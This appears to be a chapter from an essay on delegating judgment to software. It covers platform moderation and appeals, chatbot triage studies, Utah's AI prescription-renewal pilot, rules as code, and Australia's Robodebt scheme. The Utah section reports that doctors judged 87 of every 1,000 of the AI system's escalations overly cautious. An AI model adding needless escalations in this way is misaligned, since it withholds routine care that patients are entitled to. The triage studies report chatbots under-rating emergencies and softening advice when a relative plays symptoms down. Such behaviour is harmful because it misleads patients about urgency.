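*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a division of labour in which models decide easy cases and, for hard ones, pick out the relevant passages and rules for a human expert. In this arrangement, known as escalation, the model's duty is to recognise when a case is hard. A model can be confident and wrong about a hard case, and then no human reviews it. After the breast cancer decision, Meta improved how Instagram's software reads text in images, and in one 30-day period this sent 2,500 posts to reviewers that it would previously have removed. The old system would have treated all of these hard cases as easy. According to TechRound, language models also take posts out of the reviewers' queue when they are confident that the posts are harmless.

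The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns a failure to escalate. An Instagram account with over 70,000 followers twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta reviewed neither post promptly, and acted only because the journalist knew people who worked there. The first complaint led Meta to remove a different post, which insulted the journalist. Meta identified the threats and permanently disabled the account only after the second complaint. The Board agreed with the ban but pointed out that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

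The Oversight Board wants Meta to give reviewers a more detailed framework for these decisions that still leaves them some discretion. In its full decision, it warns that too much prescription "can lead to a robotic analysis" that misses signs of harm, while too much discretion lets two reviewers reach different results from the same facts. This is the problem of open texture in a company's rulebook, and replacing the reviewers with software does not remove it. Meta says people will keep a key role in its riskiest decisions, such as appeals against account bans and reports to the police.

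### Notice and appeal

In the EU, a platform that removes a post must tell the user why. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a statement of reasons that identifies the law or rule in question, the facts relied on and any use of automated means. Software can reliably fill in these statements, but the user may not learn anything from them. For example, a notice that cites "hateful conduct" may not identify which word led to the removal. Online platforms also send the statements to a public database, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, so that outsiders can follow moderation almost in real time.

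The database now holds billions of statements, but its totals are a poor measure of how platforms moderate speech. *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, which aggregates the official data, warns that a few marketplaces dominate the totals. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. The share of automated decisions across the whole database therefore mostly reflects decisions about product listings.

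The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break these down by language. This may be its most useful provision for judging whether a delegation was justified, but the error rate depends on what is counted. The classifier in the table has an error rate of 1% across all posts and 91% among removals, and a user would need the second figure to know how likely a removal is to be mistaken.

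Appeals give the platform information that it lacked when it first judged a post. At the Board's suggestion, Meta began letting users who appeal say why they posted something. In February 2024 it received more than seven million appeals over hate speech removals, and eight in ten of these users gave a reason. A third of them said the post was a joke, and a fifth said they had meant to raise awareness. These explanations don't prove what a user intended, but no classifier had access to them before.

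Article 20 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms to make those decisions solely by automated means. An automatic rejection like the one in the Al-Shifa case would break this rule if the user were in the EU. The law thus permits platforms to fully delegate the first decision, but not the appeal. This ensures that a person has the chance to correct the machine's mistakes, though they may not do so.

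The Board received more than 750 eligible comments on the bullseye case, largely from people who did not understand why Meta had banned them or thought it was wrong. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material, and many believed that no human had considered their appeals. People who feel wronged are more likely to comment, and they cannot see how Meta reached its decisions. Still, a false accusation of this kind is so serious that platforms should not delegate the removal of new images as readily as the removal of known abuse images, because the software has only a score for new ones. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*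 (2025).

Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports that platforms reversed nearly 50 million moderation decisions in the Act's first two years. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, which overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved disputes, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Neither figure is an error rate, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, and others never appeal. The independent bodies also depend on the platforms for evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, the platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content, so the centre could not review the decision independently.

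### The case for automating more

Platforms are nevertheless automating moderation quickly. In 2025 TikTok put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk and said automated systems already removed over 85% of the content it took down for breaking its rules. By mid-2026, language models had replaced half of Meta's requests for human review, and the company aimed to raise that share to 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the contractors that had supplied Meta's reviewers.

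The strongest argument for this is scale. At a minute per post, reviewing only the flagged posts in the example would take about 2,300 moderators a day, while reviewing all the posts would take over 200,000. As the bullseye posts show, people suffer from what platforms fail to review as well as from what they wrongly remove. Software can also work in languages for which a company has hired few moderators. Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages.

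Consistency is a weaker argument for automated moderation than it looks. A program can apply one rule to every copy of a post, which thousands of contractors cannot, but only if the company sets it up to do so. Meta labelled some copies of a recording as manipulated and not others, in a case where the recording supposedly caught two politicians in Iraqi Kurdistan discussing election fraud. Engadget's *The Oversight Board calls Meta's uneven AI moderation 'incoherent and unjustifiable'* quotes the Board's reaction in its title. A consistent system can also repeat the same mistake across copies, as the Colombian cartoon shows.

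The Board accepts that platforms need automation to find violations at this scale, but objects to relying on it alone where it cannot understand context. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations from Meta's new models. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm and coded language, and asked Meta to publish its test results. They think moderation needs independent oversight whether people or machines do it. That seems right, since a human reviewer added the cartoon to the bank.

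Aswad and colleagues also mention sparing reviewers from the most disturbing material, which is the main way automation helps moderators. That is a good reason to match known images automatically and to let models handle repetitive graphic content, as Meta plans to. But analysts still have to view new abuse images before anyone can fingerprint them, and Meta trained its language models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) points out that many of the people who helped to train such systems, and often suffered for it, now look likely to lose their jobs to them. If platforms keep too few reviewers, they will also run short of fresh human decisions for training and testing the next model.

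## Medical triage and routine prescribing

Triage means sorting patients when hospital staff cannot see them all at once. It combines the duty to estimate how urgently each patient needs treatment with the duty to decide who goes first when some will have to wait or go without.

Later events can show that an estimate of urgency was wrong, for example when a patient sent home with indigestion turns out to have had a heart attack. The order of treatment also depends on what the staff are trying to achieve. On an ordinary night, an emergency department treats the sickest patients first. After a train crash, rescuers using START, a method devised in California in the 1980s, open the airway of a casualty who isn't breathing and, if that fails, move on to someone they are more likely to save. A quiet hospital would treat the same casualty first. The condition is equally urgent at the crash, but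 the rescuers move on because there are too few of them.

### A triage scale step by step

Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which the physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel developed in the late 1990s. A nurse works through four questions and places the patient on one of five levels, with level 1 the most urgent.

| Question | Result | What the answer rests on |
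| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the patient need a life-saving intervention now? | If yes, level 1 | Observation in a cardiac arrest, judgment in less obvious cases |
| Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain or distress? | If yes, level 2 | Judgment, helped by the patient's own pain score |
| How many kinds of resource will the patient need, such as blood tests or an X-ray? | None, level 5; one, level 4; more, go on to the last question | A count of things that haven't happened yet |
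| Are the vital signs in the danger zone? | If yes, consider level 2; otherwise level 3 | Measurement, then judgment |

Only the last question starts with a measurement. For adults, the danger zone is a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92%. Even then, the nurse only has to consider moving the patient to a more urgent level, because a heart rate of 104 is less worrying in someone who has just run from the car park.

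To count resources, the nurse predicts what a doctor will order and applies the scale's counting rules, under which any number of blood tests is one resource and a tablet is none. Software trained on past visits may well make this prediction better. "High-risk" is a standard that requires judgment, and experienced nurses apply it partly by looking at the patient. Software that receives only a typed complaint and vital signs has to apply it without information about the patient's appearance, such as grey skin or sweating.

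Nurses often assign patients the wrong triage level. Sax and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in California and compared each patient's level with the care they later needed. Nurses had placed about 3% of patients too low and 29% too high. Among patients who needed a life-saving intervention, nurses had assigned only 66% to the two most urgent levels. An AI system would not need to be very accurate to match these results, but a hospital that used one would still be liable for its mistakes wherever courts treat the duty to patients as non-delegable.

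### Ranking patients by formula

Transplant services already leave the ranking to a formula. Since 2002 the American transplant network has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by their MELD score, which originally used three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin rises as the liver fails, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises as the kidneys fail. If a patient's creatinine doubles from 1 to 2 mg/dL, the score goes up by 6.6 points. Anyone with the test results can check a patient's score mechanically.

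Researchers at the Mayo Clinic fitted the weights in the liver allocation score, including 9.57, to predict deaths among patients having a procedure for complications of cirrhosis. Nobody chose that number on moral grounds. The transplant network, acting under federal rules, made the moral choice to give livers to the patients most likely to die without one rather than to those who would gain the most years of life.

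The fitted weights still had a moral effect. Creatinine comes from muscle, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman whose kidneys were failing as badly as a man's got a lower score and waited longer. In 2023 the network adopted a new version of the score that adds 1.33 points for women, along with other changes.

People set the weights for lungs directly. Under the score introduced in March 2023, a patient can earn up to 25 points for the risk of dying while waiting, 25 for expected survival after the transplant, 20 for being a child, 15 for being hard to match, 5 for having donated an organ and 10 for ease of transport. The network had asked patients, clinicians and members of the public to compare these goals in pairs, but it overlooked an effect of blood type. Patients with type O blood can receive only type O lungs, which other patients can also receive, and type O patients began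 to get fewer transplants under the new score. The network increased their points that September.

In kidney allocation, the unfairness arose before patients were ranked. Laboratories used an equation that rated Black patients' kidney function higher than that of others with the same creatinine level, so Black patients qualified for the waiting list later. The transplant network banned the adjustment in 2022 and then told hospitals to recalculate the waiting times of Black patients already on the list. By spring 2024, more than 14,000 people had received extra waiting time, about two years on average, but the correction came too late for patients who had already died. Hospitals could correct the waiting times because they could rerun the written equation without the adjustment, but they could not have recalculated the effects of prejudice in thousands of doctors' private judgments.

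A formula of this kind takes over what Danaher calls a tragic choice, but its weights are public and people argue about them. It also leaves some decisions to people. Surgeons can refuse an organ, and the organisations that collect organs can skip names on the list if they fear an organ will go to waste. The New York Times reported in 2025 that these organisations had skipped names in nearly a fifth of deceased-donor transplants in 2024, so the published weights are a less reliable guide to who gets an organ than they appear.

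### A chatbot that judges urgency

Most people first have to judge at home how urgently they need care, and many now ask a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched the month before. Clinicians wrote 60 short patient descriptions and decided how soon each patient needed care. The researchers submitted each description under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had difficulty getting care, and whether a friend or relative played the symptoms down.

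In 52% of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised less urgent care than the clinicians had. It sent patients with a stroke or a severe allergic reaction to hospital. But it told some patients with impending respiratory failure or diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood) to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

When someone in the vignette played the symptoms down, the advice in borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 37). If 5% of recommendations would have changed anyway, that odds ratio would raise the share to about 38%. The effect is clear, but the wide interval leaves its size uncertain. Triage nurses routinely decide how far to trust a husband who says his wife always exaggerates, and no step of the scale covers that decision.

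The system also failed at a kind of escalation, as it directed suicidal users to a crisis line less reliably when they had described a method than when they had not.

The 52% figure depends on a fairly small number of distinct emergencies, each appearing 16 times, so leaving out one that the system handled badly could change it a great deal. No nurses or doctors took the same test for comparison. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company keeps updating the model.

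In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro and colleagues (2026) tested that reply. They objected that the original prompts required a choice between four letters and ruled out clarifying questions. They gave 17 scenarios to five general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in this exam style and as messages a patient might write. All five models recommended hospital care for the patient with diabetic ketoacidosis every time. For asthma, the share of correct answers rose from 48% in the exam style to 80% with patient-style messages. Some models recommended emergency care in their own words but picked a less urgent letter when required to choose. Huang similarly found that a yes-or-no format distorts moral verdicts.

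Across all the scenarios, though, the more natural format improved accuracy by only about 6 percentage points, and the retest did not include ChatGPT Health. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results are better evidence about how to test a triage system than about how well current ones perform.

Conversations with real people can also make the advice worse. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what was wrong and what they should do. Models from 2024 working alone named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right level of care 56% of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 45% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some users left out important symptoms, and others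 got good advice and didn't follow it. A hospital or insurer that tests a model only on complete, well-written descriptions will overestimate how well it protects patients.

### Comparisons with clinicians

AI has done better than doctors in some tests based on real patients. In *Science*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) used the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. With only the information available at triage, OpenAI's o1 model gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two experienced doctors. The model dates from 2024, so newer ones would probably do better.

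However, this was a test of diagnosis, and a nurse can rightly call a patient urgent without knowing what is wrong. The doctors also worked from text and couldn't look at the patient, which removed one of their advantages. In an earlier study that was closer to triage, Williams and colleagues (2024) asked which of two emergency patients was more urgent. On 500 pairs, GPT-4 was right 88% of the time and a doctor 86%.

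In the largest recent study, Korom and colleagues (2025), working with OpenAI, followed 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had AI software that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. This is good evidence for using AI to check clinicians, but it is little evidence about full delegation, because the clinicians saw every patient and made every decision.

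Doctronic, an American company, cited its own study when it asked the state of Utah to give its AI system more autonomy by letting it renew prescriptions. In 500 urgent-care video visits, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time, and its treatment plan matched 99.2% of the time. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the system's in 36.1% of cases. The company's founders co-wrote the study, and agreement on treatment is easy to reach when most patients have minor complaints.

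### Utah's renewal agreement

Utah accepted, and the service opened to patients in January 2026. A 2024 state law allows Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to waive regulations temporarily so companies can test AI products. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled it did not plan to intervene.

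The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. It covers 192 drugs, from vitamin E to blood thinners and antidepressants. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Controlled substances are excluded, and the company also left out injectable drugs.

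Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or the pill bottle. The software reads the drug and dose and compares them with records from Surescripts, a network that shows what pharmacies have dispensed. Patients then answer questions about the details of the medicine, the condition it treats, whether it is working, side effects, other medicines, recent changes in health, allergies and symptoms. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system sends the renewal to a pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI.

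Much of this duty could be written down. A program can check mechanically whether the name on the bottle matches the patient, the drug is on the list and the dose is unchanged. The interaction check is partly mechanical too, but like Baker's pharmacy software, it covers only the medicines recorded in the system. For example, the list includes a cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine, which could harm a patient who forgot to mention taking Parnate.

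Under the agreement, the system must send other cases to a doctor. Some triggers are rules, such as a newer prescription with a different dose, or a request from the patient or the pharmacist. Another trigger applies when "clinical complexity exceeds predetermined safety thresholds". The agreement does not state those thresholds, so the system has to judge which cases need a doctor. Utah's second renewal pilot, which Legion Health runs for psychiatric drugs, has more specific triggers. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, its system must escalate if it detects pregnancy, suicidal thoughts, severe side effects or signs of mania. An auditor can check whether the system escalated a patient who reported being pregnant, but would struggle to check whether it correctly judged a case to be simple.

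Doctors' involvement shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase but doesn't set a minimum rate at which the system must match doctors' decisions. In an April 2026 letter, the state added that the system must show consistent safety in one phase before it moves to the next. The company's description of the second phase may be less strict than the agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will review a 10% sample at that stage, whereas the agreement requires a review of every decision.

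### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, which quotes the state's data sheet, reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the remaining cases, that doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals, a figure Fierce Healthcare also reports. Doctors judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

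For 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What the system did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalated | The escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalated | The escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

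The first doctor therefore agreed with the system's handling of about 85% of all requests. The 97% figure is biased upward, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected. If the second doctor had also reviewed the 655 approved renewals, they might have objected to some of them.

A disagreement between a doctor and the system is not necessarily the system's error. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reported that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents in an update about three months into the pilot. Outside testers had found weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system. The state did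 not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

There are two better reasons for caution. The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has since begun an independent evaluation. They also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system never asked about a patient's fainting spell, the reviewer would not know about it and would approve the renewal.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests instead of escalating them. The state welcomes the system's caution and wrote in its data sheet, about reducing it, that "we aren't rushing to see that happen". Unless the system gets better at telling unnecessary escalations from appropriate ones, tuning it to escalate less will eliminate some of the 193 appropriate escalations along with some of the 87 unnecessary ones.

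### What 250 patients can show

If a review of 250 cases finds no serious errors, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the serious error rate, with 95% confidence. If each of the 250 patients makes one request and the system recommends renewal for 72% of them, doctors review only about 180 recommended renewals, and the limit for those is 1.7%. If the reviewers would notice only half of the serious errors, that limit rises to 3.3%.

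The 250 patients are also spread over 192 drugs. If 25 of them take blood thinners, a clean record for those patients would be compatible with a serious error in about one of every nine such renewals. In the second phase, 1,250 clean cases would lower the overall limit on the serious error rate to 0.24%, but rarely used drugs would still have few cases each. In the third phase, the chance that a doctor reviews a particular renewal is at most one in ten, and the patient may have taken the pills before the review.

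The first phase can detect a system that often makes dangerous errors, but not one that makes them once in 200 renewals. That doesn't make the system worse than a busy doctor, whose error rate on renewals hardly anyone measures.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and they denied that renewal is routine. They think each refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works, and that without this assessment patients may stay on a poor treatment for years. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the American College of Physicians later wrote to Utah officials with similar concerns.

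The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explained that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It also objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. A month later, on 21 May, the members present at a public meeting voted unanimously to ratify the letter, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The board and the state have since formed a working group.

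The state's main reply answers only part of the objection. Review by a doctor makes the first phase safe, but the pilot is meant to test whether the state can do without most of that review, and the board doubted that it could.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May gave a fuller defence when it considered whether the system should have to see a patient's full medical record. The memo points out that many human renewals are less careful than the board described. Doctors covering for a colleague often work through a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many medicines without asking the prescriber. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so the alternative to the system may be no renewal.

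That is a strong argument, but its main weakness, which the memo acknowledges, is that a pharmacist giving an emergency refill may know the patient, and a doctor in an emergency department can examine them. A patient's history matters most in chronic illness, which the pilot covers. The memo also defends the list of drugs by saying that it excludes those needing routine laboratory tests, yet it mentions that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list.

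The Office decided against requiring the full record. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and that it document why any patients decline. This keeps the service open to people without a doctor, but leaves the system with less information about some of the patients who most need careful review.

The memo also proposed new rules for particular drugs. It would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, or clopidogrel, which stops platelets from clumping, would have to answer questions about bruising, bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. These patients would also need a doctor's visit at about 90 days and up-to-date laboratory results. The system could never renew a short course of steroids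 by itself.

These proposals show how a duty of judgment can gradually become a set of rules. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards noticed the dangers, clinical experts advised on what to ask, and a program can now include those questions every time, while a tired doctor may forget them. Someone still has to notice the next danger, and doctors who see one renewal in ten or twenty will have fewer chances to do so.

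### Insurance and the position by December 2026

The agreement waives the rules on who may renew a prescription, but injured patients can still sue. The state also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled. A prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who made no decision about the patient.

Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Insurance can give an injured patient someone to collect from. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, notes in the article that the courts have not worked out how liability applies, mostly because nobody has brought them the question. Until at least May, Doctronic's terms of service also said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice"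 and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The policy memo proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. A company that insures itself against malpractice claims while telling patients they cannot bring any has not clearly accepted responsibility for its decisions.

The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement's first 12 months ended in late October, with one extension of up to a year available. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the state has granted the extension or allowed the company to renew prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval.

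The wider experiment has since grown. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The state has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once its system has proved safe. The reviews of its first 250 patients will contain no evidence about those drugs, because those patients could not request them.

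## Automating compliance with the law

Doctronic needed a waiver because Utah law restricts who may renew a prescription. Compliance with that restriction is easy to automate, since a program can look up whether the prescriber has a licence. For many legal duties, a program can settle only part of what compliance requires.

| Legal duty | What a program can settle | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
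| File a return by 31 January | Whether it arrived in time | Whether a late filer had a reasonable excuse |
| Apply a tax rate | The arithmetic | Whether a payment counts as income |
| Refuse customers on a sanctions list | Whether a name resembles a listed one | Whether it is the same person |
| Report a transaction one has reasonable grounds to suspect | Whether the transaction is unusual | Whether it has an innocent explanation |
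| Act proportionately or in good faith | Some of the facts | The weighing, or the honesty of whoever acts |

The duties at the top leave little room for judgment, but people can still set up the software badly. In 2019 Apple paid $466,912 to settle American sanctions claims after its screening tool failed to match the developer "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the official list. In 2024 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Starling Bank £29 million, partly because its software had since 2017 checked customers against only a fraction of the sanctions list. Either company could have found the fault by running every listed name, with common variations in spelling, through its own software.

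### Rules as code

Rules as code means publishing law in a form that a computer can execute, so that banks and benefits offices don't each have to write their own version. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, notes that people disagree about what the term covers. Some translate existing statutes, while others draft the text and the code together. As early as 1986, researchers at Imperial College London published a translation of much of the British Nationality Act into a logic program.

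A programmer who translates a statute into code has to resolve ambiguities that a reader can leave open. The American lawyer Layman Allen pointed out that even "unless" is ambiguous. Suppose a statute provides that late filers must pay a penalty unless they were ill. This could mean that no late filer who was ill has to pay. It could also mean only that this provision doesn't penalise them, in which case another provision still might. The programmer has to choose one reading before the program can determine whether a late filer who was ill owes a penalty.

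In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) observed 15 teams as they each turned part of the American bankruptcy code into an online advice tool. Nine teams had only computer science students, and six paired a computer science student with a law student. The passage covers debts from fraud, family support obligations and student loans, and a person can have all three. Only two tools handled all three kinds of debt correctly, one from each type of team. Some tools ended the questions after the first "yes", so a user who owed child support might never learn about relief for student loans.

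This part of the passage should have been easy to encode. Three kinds of debt make only eight combinations, and someone who knew the law could have tested them all in a few minutes. But in half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in the testing.

The passage also allows relief from student loans that would cause "undue hardship", which is a standard. Most of the teams without a law student simply asked users whether repayment would cause them undue hardship. Five of the six mixed teams used the courts' tests for hardship but made them stricter than the law. These were students working for a few hours, and professionals with more time might do better. The participants also did not notice their mistakes, which is more worrying.

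Encoding a law can also expose errors. When Denis Merigoux and colleagues rewrote the French rules on family benefits in Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, they found a bug in the official software. Matthew Waddington, who drafts legislation in Jersey, recommended an incremental approach in an interview with Soni and Adithya (2025), *On Rules as Code, Legislative Drafting, and Discretion*. That seems sensible, because a mistake in shared code would affect every office that used it. A statute normally prevails over software that contradicts it, but somebody has to prove the contradiction first, which took more than four years in Australia.

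### Robodebt

Australian benefits such as Newstart, for unemployed people, and Austudy, for students, depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported for the year or part of it. *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (Browne and Brumby-Rendell, 2020) explains that the welfare agency, Centrelink, had compared its records with the tax office's since 2001. If they differed and the recipient could not explain why, staff asked the employer for the fortnightly figures. Centrelink could pursue about 20,000 potential debts a year this way, compared with 20,000 a week under Robodebt.

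The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes a procedure that began in 2015. Software divided a person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight. Centrelink invited the person to explain any difference and demanded repayment if they didn't.

Suppose someone earned A$1,300 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost their shifts and spent the other 13 on benefit with no income. They declared this correctly. Their annual income was A$16,900, which averages A$650 over 26 fortnights, so the software would infer that they had hidden A$650 in every fortnight on benefit. Klapdor, in *Raising the allowance income free area*, gives the income test for some of the years that Robodebt covered. The first A$62 a fortnight was free, each dollar from there to A$250 reduced the benefit by 50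 cents, and each dollar above that reduced it by 60 cents. The supposed overpayment per fortnight was therefore:

0.50 × (250 − 62) + 0.60 × (650 − 250) = 94 + 240 = A$334

Over 13 fortnights this adds up to a debt of A$4,342, although the person owed nothing, and Centrelink often added a 10% penalty. If the employer had reported the exact dates of the 13 fortnights of work, the software would have spread the income over only those fortnights and found no debt. But a casual worker can stay on an employer's books all year, even when they work for only part of it.

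The Robodebt software's arithmetic was correct, so a formal proof that it divided properly would have succeeded. But the software applied the wrong rule. The law required using what a person had earned in a particular fortnight, while the software calculated what they would have earned if every fortnight had been the same. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* describes an analysis by the social security expert Peter Whiteford, which found that almost nobody with earnings had completely stable ones.

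Robodebt also shifted the burden of proof. Centrelink had previously gathered evidence that a debt existed, but now recipients had to show that it did not, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. Nobody had told them to expect this. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, said that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money" (quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*).

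In Deanna Amato's case, adding a human did not solve the problem. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), Centrelink wrote to an address that Amato had left in 2014. In February 2018, a compliance officer applied the averaged figures and found a provisional debt. Three minutes later, an officer rang Amato and left a message. After another unanswered call the next day, an officer adopted the averaged income. Under their instructions, staff could rely on the income Amato had declared at the time only if they could verify it in conversation with her. The error came from the procedure, which the officers seem to have followed.

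Centrelink claimed A$3,215.38 and took Amato's tax refund. Centrelink asked for the payslips only after Amato sued, and then found an overpayment of A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded the case, and the court declared that the decision-maker had no material that could show a debt existed.

Officials had known of the legal problem for years. Departmental advice in 2014 warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, yet the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way Centrelink calculated overpayments would not change. A pilot then suggested that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Managers still measured success by the number of reviews and the money saved. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials concealed information, and the Ombudsman concluded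 that the scheme complied with the law.

The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Royal Commission knew of people who had died by suicide after being told they owed debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading other officials. It did not refer the two to prosecutors, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

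Centrelink could safely have delegated the choice of which records to examine. Averaging is a reasonable way to make that choice, provided that somebody then obtains the fortnightly figures. Robodebt instead treated a discrepancy found by averaging as proof of a debt.

The Royal Commission recommended giving people affected by automated decisions a clear path to review, and publishing the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Publication would have helped here, since an expert could have spotted the mistake in a single line of the procedure. Terry Carney, who set aside some of these debts as a tribunal member in 2017, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that changes since the inquiry protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

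### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency automated a harder judgment by letting its system, MiDAS, decide by itself whether a claimant had committed fraud. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between workers' and employers' records. Fraud requires intent, but the system often inferred intent from a claimant's failure to answer an online questionnaire. The agency had sent the questionnaire to accounts that many claimants no longer used. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* adds that a data-import fault often left the system without some of the information it needed.

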